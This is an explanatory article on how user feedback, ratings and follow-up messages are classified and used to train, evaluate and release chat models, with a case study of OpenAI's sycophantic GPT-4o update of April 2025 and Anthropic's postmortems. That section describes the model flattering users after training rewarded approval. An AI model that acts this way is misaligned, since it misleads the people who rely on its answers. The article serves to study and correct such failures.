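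Most studies use the five categories that Don-Yehiya and colleagues proposed in 2024, four of them adapted from earlier research on chatbot errors:

- **Rephrasing:** the user repeats the request, often in other words.
- **Correction:** the user points out a mistake and explains how to fix it.
- **Complaint without correction:** the user objects but doesn't explain how to fix the problem.
- **Request for clarification:** the user questions the response or asks for something it should have included.
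- **Praise:** the user thanks the model or confirms that the response was good.

Suppose someone asks for a lentil soup recipe for four people, without onion, and the first recipe contains an onion. The user objects and gets a second recipe. They then ask about the lentils, ask for a wine recommendation, and come back after dinner to complain about the soup. Ideally, the program would produce this:

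| User's message | Passage marked | Category | Response it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I said no onion. Use celery." | The whole message | Correction | First recipe |
| "Great, thanks! But is 200 g of lentils enough for four?" | "Great, thanks!" | Praise | Second recipe |
| The same message | "is 200 g of lentils enough for four?" | Request for clarification | Second recipe |
| "Which wine goes with it?" | None | No feedback | None |
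| "The soup was far too salty." | The whole message | Complaint without correction | Second recipe |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all feedback as being about the latest response, although users sometimes mean an earlier one. A simple program following that rule would get the last row wrong, because it would link the complaint about salt to the wine recommendation.

The message about lentils contains both praise and a question. Liu and colleagues give each message a single label, so their scheme would record only one of these, but only 5 of the 443 messages they annotated fitted more than one category.

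The complaint about onion in the recipe is fair because the user ruled out onion from the start. If they had mentioned it only after seeing the recipe, they would have been expressing a personal preference, and the recipe would have been fine for anyone else who asked the same question. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a second model to filter out such preferences, which left 47.9% of the feedback. A human reviewer checked a sample of the model's decisions and agreed with 86.1% of them.

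### How accurate the detection is

As a first step for the 2024 paper, one author read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people try out and compare models. Removing offensive and non-English conversations left 223, of which 77 contained feedback. Earlier researchers had found only 11 instances of feedback in a sample of 100 conversations from 2019, when chatbots were much worse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that people give more feedback when they can talk to a model more naturally.

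Mixtral, an open model, then searched the same conversations. It marked 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, a precision of 43%. Those 58 made up 57% of the 101 instances the author had marked by hand, and Mixtral put 38 of the 58 in the right category. It never mislabeled praise as criticism or criticism as praise. Some of the errors were debatable. For example, one user asked how the model worked, got a general answer, and then asked whether they could build it on their own computer. Mixtral labeled the second question a request for clarification, while the author labeled it a new question.

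People disagree about such cases too. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When a second person checked part of the 2024 sample for feedback, kappa was 0.65, which is decent but leaves plenty of disagreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two people agree on 80% of messages but would agree on 70% by chance, kappa is 0.33.

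Mixtral then extracted 173,859 examples of feedback from the full collection. If its precision stayed at 43%, about 99,000 of them weren't feedback by the author's standard.

Finding feedback in whole conversations is harder than labelling passages already known to contain it. Liu and colleagues annotated every user message after the first in 109 conversations and tested GPT-4o-mini on them. It categorized 22% of messages correctly with the original prompt and 49% with a new prompt that included examples, but even with the new prompt it found only 36% of the feedback. Newer models probably do better, but they can't resolve cases where people disagree.

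In the WildChat conversations that Liu and colleagues annotated, 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn onwards contained feedback. People who get what they want early tend to leave, so long conversations contain a larger share of the difficult cases. The high rate of feedback therefore doesn't mean that models get worse as a conversation goes on. A company that trained mainly on written feedback would learn a lot about its failures but very little about the answers that worked the first time.

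### Satisfaction in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI has estimated user satisfaction across ChatGPT from the messages users send after a response. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The sample covered the Free, Plus and Pro plans but excluded deleted conversations and users who had opted out of training or reported being under 18.

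Software first removed personal details from the conversations, which no researcher read. GPT-5 then labelled each interaction "good", "bad" or "unknown", depending on whether the user's next message expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It had access to up to ten earlier messages and the two that followed.

Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. The ratio of good to bad was above 7 for self-expression, which includes small talk and personal reflection, but only 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for creating and analysing images and other media.

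Better models may explain some of the improvement, but the mix of topics also changed. Technical help fell from 12% of messages to about 5% in a year, which would raise the overall ratio even if the answers stayed the same. Images and other media grew from 2% to just over 7%, which would lower it.

The good-to-bad ratio looks very different from the 2024 results of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who extracted about 15 times as much negative feedback as positive. The users and models were different, but the definitions probably matter more. Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted a response as successful only if the user praised or confirmed it, and treated every rephrased request or request for clarification as negative. OpenAI didn't publish the prompt for its satisfaction labels, so outsiders can't tell what a message needed to count as "good". Satisfaction figures from written feedback are hard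 to interpret without these definitions.

Chatterji and colleagues also compared the labels with ratings that users gave directly. On both measures, people were happier when they asked for information or advice than when they asked ChatGPT to produce something. This agreement supports the broad pattern, but the two measures could still differ for many individual conversations.

The individual labels are questionable. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the study, OpenAI validated its classifiers on only 149 WildChat conversations, and human annotators barely agreed on the quality of interactions (kappa 0.13). Like a biased survey score, the labels may still show a large change over time.

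### Does feedback produce better answers?

A message such as "you forgot the axis labels" should help a model improve its answer, but it is less clear whether such feedback also helps the model answer other people's requests.

Liu and colleagues tested this with conversations in which users had complained. They had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new answers, one based on the user's request alone and the other based on the request, the original answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set.

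They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people for the test, and on 500 longer and more complex questions from WildBench, which come from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers. These are the results with training data from WildChat:

| Model and test | Before training | Trained on answers written from scratch | Trained on answers written with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
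| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildBench | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Mistral gained a great deal just from imitating a stronger model, so the difference between the last two columns shows the effect of the feedback itself. Feedback helped on the short questions but hurt on the harder ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already contain clear instructions, and that a model trained to guess users' unspoken wishes may follow those instructions less closely.

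#### Testing the judge

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued in 2026 that the feedback was useful and that automatic evaluation had hidden its value. They had two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, each revise 1,000 flawed answers from real conversations, once with the user's feedback and once without.

An LLM judge then evaluated the revisions in two tests. In the first, it received the feedback and assessed whether each revision had solved the problem. In the second, it received the conversation and both revisions, but not the feedback, and chose the better revision. Cases where only the revision written with feedback solved the problem are the most revealing, because a good judge should choose that revision every time.

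| Real conversations | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Problems solved with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Cases where only the revision with feedback solved the problem | 215 | 274 |
| Judge preferred that revision | 34% | 54% |
| Judge preferred the revision that hadn't solved it | 63% | 41% |

For the large model, the judge preferred the corrected answer less than half the time. Someone relying on such preferences could therefore conclude that feedback made the answers worse.

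Real complaints can be vague or mistaken, so the researchers also had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in answers to 500 difficult questions and write short, casual feedback to go with them. There were four kinds of error, including swapping cause and effect and leaving out a crucial detail. In one example, a database command should delete only inactive accounts, but the altered version deletes all of them.

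With this feedback, the large model fixed 95.6% of the planted errors, compared with 86.3% without it. The paper gives two sets of figures for the small model, but both show a gain of more than 30 percentage points. Less detailed feedback also helped. On a smaller sample, the small model gained about 17 points from feedback that identified the problem without giving the solution, and 10 points from feedback that only marked the answer wrong.

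The judge did better on planted errors but still made many mistakes. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the error, the judge preferred that revision in 54.6% of cases for the large model and about 81% for the small one. One explanation is that models struggle to recognise errors they can't fix themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it had fixed the error unaided and 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback.

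Style may be another reason. Revisions written without feedback changed the tone or formatting more often, and the content less often, than those written with it. A judge that overlooks the missing line in the database command can rate a tidier answer higher.

#### Limits of the test

The results on real conversations depend on a second LLM judge, which decided whether a revision had solved the problem. When people checked a sample of its decisions, agreement was strong for planted errors (kappa 0.81) but weak for real conversations (kappa 0.24). Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, it can be low even when raw agreement is fairly high. For example, if the second judge and the human checkers each marked 80% of revisions as solving the problem, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would correspond to about 76% raw agreement. Even so, some of the 215 "solved"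 cases probably weren't solved, and in those cases the first judge may have been right to prefer the other answer.

This judge also saw the same feedback as the model that wrote the revision, so on real conversations it measured whether the model had done what the user asked. That isn't always an improvement, because a user can insist on a wrong answer. The planted errors avoid most of this problem because the researchers knew what was wrong, but the complaints were artificial and probably clearer than most real ones. Gemini models both planted the errors and judged the results.

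The researchers also could not check the judge's preferences against human ones. In a small trial, people found the comparisons too difficult because the answers were long and covered many subjects.

The earlier experiments by Liu and colleagues support part of the explanation. They used a reward model to compare answers written with feedback and answers written from scratch for the LMSYS conversations. The answers written with feedback won only 19% of comparisons when the reward model had just the original request, but 48% when it also had the user's complaint. Leaving out the complaint therefore lowered the scores of answers that used the feedback. But including it only made the two kinds of answer score about equally, so the missing complaint can't be the whole reason that feedback failed to help.

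The 2026 experiments are good evidence that feedback helps a model repair the answer the user complained about. They don't overturn the WildBench result, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models. Feedback may be useful for repairs but a poor guide to answering new questions.

### Training on users' follow-up messages

Researchers have tried several ways to train models on written feedback. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models on 8,448 responses that users had praised. A human rater preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' answers in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. The original models were a weak baseline, however, because they had not been trained to act as assistants, and almost any collection of decent answers would have improved them.

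#### Rewriting the answer

Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, make more use of complaints. When a user asks for changes, the model rewrites its previous answer using that feedback. Training then makes the rewrite more likely relative to the original. The model is also given a summary of the user's preferences, drawn from their past conversations.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way. In a study, ten participants preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 72.6% of the time. When an LLM judge compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, the original Llama won 32.5% of the time and the trained version won 52.0%.

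Most of that improvement didn't require feedback. When the researchers repeated the procedure with answers the model rewrote from scratch, the win rate was 46.3%, so feedback accounted for about 6 of the 20 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of how well models follow instructions, scores were nearly equal (35.2% with feedback and 34.7% without). These figures may understate the benefit of feedback if LLM judges undervalue corrections, but they give little reason to expect a large one.

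The method also depends on quality filters, without which training improved the win rate by only 2.5 points. One filter discards a rewrite if a reward model scores it lower than the original answer. This removes harmful or confused feedback, but it also lets an automatic score override users' corrections. If Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right, the filter may discard some of the corrections that would help the model most.

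In a separate test of reasoning, Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong, without correcting it. Training on the solutions rewritten in response raised the average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. This shows that a model can learn from a hint about where its mistake is. But the hints came from expert annotations, and ordinary users often can't find the faulty step.

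#### Learning in hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the user's next message as a hint and calculates how that hint would have changed the model's original answer. The method doesn't need a classifier, a rewrite or a reward model.

Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for one word. The system goes back to the original question, adds the complaint as a hint, and recalculates the probability of each token in the answer. "YES" remains likely, but the comma and the words after it become much less so. Each token gets a score:

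score = log(probability with the hint / probability without the hint)

If the comma's probability falls from 60% to 6%, for example, its score is log(0.1), or about −2.3. Training makes tokens with negative scores less likely and those with positive scores more likely, so the model gradually learns to answer as if it had already seen the complaint.

If the user changes the subject, the hint has little effect and the scores stay close to zero. The system can therefore train on ordinary conversations without first sorting feedback from new requests.

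Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for the user feedback they contained. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on that test, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on a set of hard prompts that are mostly about mathematics and coding.

An LLM judge scores AlpacaEval, so the dispute about judges applies here too. Two of the other tests don't need a judge. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions, and MMLU-Pro has known correct answers. Qwen3-8B gained 1.1 points on IFEval and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro. When the researchers trained it on randomly chosen conversations instead, it gained 0.6 points on IFEval and nothing on MMLU-Pro. The method seems to work, but the improvements are small.

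The gains from adapting to individual users were much larger. In one test, a simulated user preferred short, casual answers that a beginner could understand. After 50 interactions, the adapted Qwen3-4B beat the original in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200 it did so in over 95%. When the user's preferences reversed, the model adapted again. A language model both played the user and judged the results, so its complaints were probably more consistent than a real person's.

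A model that adapts to its users also adapts to their bad requests. Liu and colleagues read examples of praise and found users praising models for complying with requests the models should have refused, sometimes to encourage them to go further. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish such encouragement from honest feedback. They suggest adding principles to the hint so that the model considers whether to follow the user's reaction before learning from it, but they haven't tested this.

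## How ratings influence which model is released

OpenAI runs a series of checks to decide whether to release a new version of a model. It considers users' ratings last, after the version has passed its safety tests.

### From candidate to release

In the year after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each one, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them in a single model. As of May 2025, OpenAI put that model through four kinds of check:

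- In offline tests, the model answers fixed sets of questions on maths, coding and other subjects. Some of these tests cover personality.
- In spot checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it behaves as it should.
- Safety tests mostly check whether the model would help a malicious user, and also cover its answers about suicide and health.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users get the new model, and OpenAI compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

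A failed safety test can block a release, and good ratings can't make up for the failure because the A/B test comes after the safety tests. Poor ratings give OpenAI a reason to drop a model that has passed every other test.

Deciding whether to release a model is harder when users like it but staff distrust it. In early 2025, OpenAI had no firm rule for such cases. It used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress rather than to block launches, and it didn't formally treat a model's personality as a reason to block one.

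The three measures in the A/B test all depend on what users enjoy, so they are not independent checks on each other. A more flattering model could get more thumbs-up ratings, win more side-by-side comparisons and bring people back more often, all because users enjoy being flattered.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose the sycophantic update. It is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, and the company A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

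The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. If the employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI has acknowledged.

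OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh its testers' impressions against good offline results and an A/B test in which users seemed to like the model. It released the model because of the users' reaction, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about its absurd flattery. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

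The A/B test probably missed what the public noticed within days partly because flattery is pleasant at first but grating when repeated. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Sycophancy also tends to increase during a conversation. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of eight recent models, 94% of the sycophancy failures came after the first reply. People in an A/B test also see only their own conversations, while people on social media could compare screenshots and notice that ChatGPT was calling other people geniuses too.

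The people who complained loudest may also have been atypical. Some users remained fond of GPT-4o long after the April update was gone. According to Fortune (2026), users protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, partly because they found GPT-5.2 cold by comparison. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o daily.

#### What caused the flattery

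The update changed how the model used feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless individually can cause harm when combined, as in this invented example. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. Adding either new signal leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.4 points, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2.

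OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It is certain that it added the thumbs reward, had no sycophancy test for releases, and launched the model despite the testers' doubts. It didn't show that the thumbs reward alone caused the flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually, but those tests didn't measure sycophancy, so they can't be used to determine which change caused it.

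Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI's teams examined HH, they found that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This fits the company's statement about short-term feedback, but it can't fully explain the sycophancy. The version that OpenAI restored, GG, dated from late March, before the update that added the new thumbs reward, yet Sam Altman included it among the recent updates that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Something else must already have been pushing the model in that direction.

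Thumbs ratings may also have influenced OpenAI's models before the new reward. In its first statement, OpenAI described them as one of the signals it uses to teach its models to apply its principles, and seemed to treat this as routine. Neither of its two posts explains how the new reward differed from any earlier use.

OpenAI described the restored version's responses as more balanced, but kept that version partly because returning to an even earlier one would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

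### The promised reforms

After the rollback, OpenAI promised several changes to how it releases models:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its other offline tests and A/B experiments.
- It would give more weight to spot checks.
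- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, in an "alpha" phase.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The best evidence on whether this happened is in the system cards, or safety reports, that OpenAI publishes with new models, and they show clear progress on testing. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for conversations with people showing signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran them on the version of GPT-5 that it had released in August 2025, before the tests existed. That model's responses were acceptable 50.7% of the time on emotional reliance and 27.3% on mental health. An October update scored 97.6% and 92.6%. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores don't measure how often the model failed in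 ordinary use.

By March 2026, OpenAI had added simulated users who hold long conversations with the model, according to its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026). The grader checks every response, not just the last, which should help with problems that build up over many turns, such as sycophancy.

But a test for emotional reliance can miss sycophancy, because a model can praise a terrible business plan without making anyone dependent on it. The 2026 cards for GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant and the August update of GPT-5.6 give no separate sycophancy score. OpenAI may test for sycophancy without publishing the result, but it's impossible to tell from these cards whether it runs such a test before every release.

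OpenAI has partly kept its promises on early trials and communication. Before launching GPT-5.5, it collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), though such partners may differ from ordinary volunteers. In August 2026 it published a card for an update to ChatGPT's existing models, including results that had got worse, whereas it hadn't announced the April 2025 GPT-4o update in advance.

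#### When offline and live tests disagree

The promise to block launches is the hardest to check, because companies rarely announce the models they didn't release. The cards do show what OpenAI did when its test results conflicted. GPT-5.3 Instant handled conversations about self-harm worse than its predecessor in offline tests, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses on the subject during a live experiment. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

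OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the previous model in simulated conversations about self-harm. But a live experiment again showed no increase in bad responses, and OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a similar check for self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance.

As in the GPT-4o decision, a reassuring live test outweighed a warning from elsewhere. But the April 2025 live test measured what users liked, while these experiments looked for harmful responses, which is a better thing to test. It is also reasonable to expect live and offline results to differ somewhat, because the offline tests use deliberately difficult conversations that rarely come up in practice.

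But a small live experiment is likely to miss rare problems. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test group of 10,000 people would include about seven such users, too few to reveal whether a new model responded to them somewhat worse. The cards don't give the size of the experiments, so outsiders can't judge how reassuring the results are.

#### Using past conversations instead of new ratings

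OpenAI can also test a model on real conversations without exposing anyone to it. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final response to each. Software then labelled the new responses for problems. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5 would potentially violate its harassment policy, before other safeguards. The method can't measure satisfaction directly, since no user sees the new responses. However, researchers at Meta have trained a model to predict users' reactions.

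OpenAI also tests new models on conversations in which users flagged a factual error. The new model responds, and a language model with web access checks the facts. Individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those by GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol cut factual errors by roughly 60% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant on the flagged conversations and two other sets of prompts.

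Using feedback to find difficult test cases is safer than choosing the model with the highest ratings. A fact check determines whether the new answer is better, so flattery doesn't help. The test still leaves out errors that users didn't notice, which may be the most harmful ones.

### Ratings and reports as an alarm

Some faults appear only after release. Boris Cherny has said that the Claude Code survey helps his team spot incidents more quickly. Two Anthropic accounts of faults in 2025 and 2026 show how difficult it is to spot them quickly.

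| Fault | Effect | Began | First fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Worse responses | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Error in generating text | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, broken code | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler bug | Claude sometimes missed the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 or 10 |
| Lower default for how much Claude reasons | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
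| Claude's earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | Forgetful, repetitive work | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | Worse code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes the first three faults. Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

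The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4, too few to noticeably change a satisfaction score. If users normally rate 80% of sessions "good" and a fault ruins 0.8% of all sessions, the share of "good" ratings would fall to 79.4%, a change that would take tens of thousands of ratings to detect. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. If it had ruined 16% of sessions for long enough, the score would have fallen noticeably, to about 67%.

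An average can also hide a serious problem that affects only a few people. Once the faulty system sent someone's request to the wrong server, it was likely to send their later requests there too. Some users therefore had one bad response after another while others noticed nothing, and the reports seemed to contradict each other.

Anthropic's own tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with the traffic change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported as feedback, which is a good reason to ask users to share a transcript after a bad rating.

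#### The Claude Code faults of 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes the other three faults. Two were deliberate changes with unwanted effects. In one, Anthropic reduced how much Claude reasons by default because long waits made the program appear frozen. In its internal tests, this made Claude slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks.

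After Anthropic lowered a default setting in Claude Code, users complained that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people left it at the new default. Anthropic then restored the higher default in response to the complaints. This seems right, since people often keep a default because they haven't noticed it or don't know what it does, so keeping it doesn't necessarily show that they are content.

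An ordinary bug deleted the reasoning. Claude Code was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once after a session had been idle for an hour, to save money. Instead, it kept clearing it on every turn, so Claude worked with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated changes inside the company made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week.

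The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic investigated users' reports with a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop in performance. The company immediately removed the instruction.

Anthropic found the early reports hard to tell apart from normal variation, as it had the previous summer. It thanked the people who used `/feedback` or posted specific, reproducible examples online, and said they allowed it to identify and fix the problems. Neither of its two accounts mentions the session survey. The survey may also have helped, but there is more public evidence that detailed reports did.

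OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, much faster than Anthropic fixed most of these faults, but OpenAI's problem was easier to fix. The flattery was easy to recognise, and OpenAI could restore an earlier version without knowing the exact cause. Anthropic had to find several overlapping faults that affected different users at different times.

Anthropic plans to have more staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public, test each line of the system prompt separately, and release risky changes gradually. A gradual release also makes ratings more useful because it can serve as an A/B test.

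### What companies say they optimise for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) describes how the company measures success. OpenAI cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. After the GPT-4o update, it changed how it uses feedback and began improving its measures of long-term usefulness, so that it wouldn't rely only on whether someone liked an answer in the moment.

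Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that HH, a version of GPT-4o, did well on both user preference and daily return visits, so tracking return visits wouldn't have prevented the GPT-4o mistake.

Heavy use can also go with poor wellbeing. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't prove that it harmed them. Either way, a company can't treat rising use as evidence that its users are doing well.

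In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to employees who spoke to the New York Times. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That goal is consistent with OpenAI's public statement, which mentions users returning daily, but it gives the company a commercial reason to favour a model that people enjoy coming back to.

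OpenAI didn't explain in its August 2025 statement how it had changed its use of feedback. The 2026 system cards list information that users provide or generate among the training data, but don't specify how much thumbs ratings affect training or the decision to release a model.

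## How ratings become a training reward

When a company uses ratings to choose between finished models, it can only accept or reject what its engineers have already built. It can also use ratings in training to change the model itself, as OpenAI did when it added a reward based on thumbs ratings to GPT-4o's training. To do this, the company has to use scattered ratings, such as thumbs and hearts, to predict how users would rate other responses, including ones no user has seen.

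### Why single ratings don't fit the usual methods

The usual reward model learns from annotators' choices between two responses to the same prompt. Training adjusts its scores *r* to reduce a measure of error called the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the function in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the assistant on preferences without a separate reward model, needs the same kind of pairs.

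A thumbs-down on a recipe gives the company only one of the two answers it needs for a comparison, because the user saw no second recipe. The company can't pair the recipe with a tax answer that another user rated thumbs-up, because the reward model might learn to score tax answers above recipes.

Pairs also make it easier to tell what a judgement is about. Both responses follow the same conversation, so the annotator's choice must depend on the responses. Han and colleagues point out that a single rating may instead reflect the user's request or something the assistant wrote earlier.

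### Predicting the reaction

One solution is to train a classifier that reads the conversation and the response and predicts the probability *p* of a reaction, such as a thumbs-up. If *s* is 1 when the user reacted and 0 when they didn't, the loss is

loss = −[s × log p + (1 − s) × log(1 − p)]

The classifier's loss is called binary cross-entropy. If the classifier predicts a 90% chance of a thumbs-up, the loss is 0.11 when the user gives one and 2.30 when they don't, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss. Over many examples, the classifier does best by predicting the true frequency, which is 20% if a fifth of similar responses get a thumbs-up.

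The result is a user signal model, which can score any new response. Han and colleagues tested whether such a classifier can also rank two responses to the same prompt. They took a public Anthropic dataset of paired comparisons, randomly discarded one response from each pair, and labelled the other good or bad. The classifier's accuracy was only 3% lower than that of a reward model trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples.

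The test was easier than learning from real users, because every label still came from an annotator who had compared two responses. Someone who presses a thumbs button has usually seen only one response, and most users don't press it.

### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which trains the assistant directly on separate responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable. It needs neither pairs of responses nor a reward model. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gambles. People compare outcomes with a reference point, and a loss affects them more than an equal gain.

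The method compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training. For each response, it calculates

r = log(probability under the new model / probability under the frozen copy)

and then a value, which depends on the label:

- desirable response: value = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))
- undesirable response: value = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))

The loss is λ_D or λ_U minus the value, so training makes desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely. The reference point z₀ estimates how much the new model differs overall from the frozen copy. The setting β, often 0.1, controls how quickly the value levels off.

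At the start of training, r and z₀ are both 0, so with λ_D set to 1, a desirable response has a value of 0.5. If training makes each token of a 200-token response 5% more likely, r rises to about 9.8. With β at 0.1 and z₀ still at 0, the value rises to 0.73. But if the model has changed just as much on everything else, z₀ rises by the same amount and the value returns to 0.5, so the model has to learn what was good about this response in particular.

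The levelling off also limits the damage from bad labels. If a response was labelled good, perhaps because the user pressed thumbs-up by mistake, it has almost no further influence once training has made it very unlikely. However, the method can also ignore correctly labelled examples that are hard to learn.

The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that

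(λ_D × number of desirable examples) / (λ_U × number of undesirable examples)

is between 1 and 1.5. With 4,000 thumbs-up, 1,000 thumbs-down and λ_D set to 1, λ_U should be between about 2.7 and 4. This balances the training data but doesn't correct non-response bias.

When the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the method still outperformed one trained with DPO on all the pairs. In another test, they kept only one response per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. The resulting model beat the reference answers in 63.1% of comparisons, against 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so this result suggests that the method did about as well as DPO with far less data.

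The researchers made most of these labels by splitting up comparisons from research datasets, so the results don't show how well the method works with thumbs ratings from a real product. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend it for feedback that is naturally binary, especially when one label is much more common. They expect DPO to work better when a company has clean comparisons.

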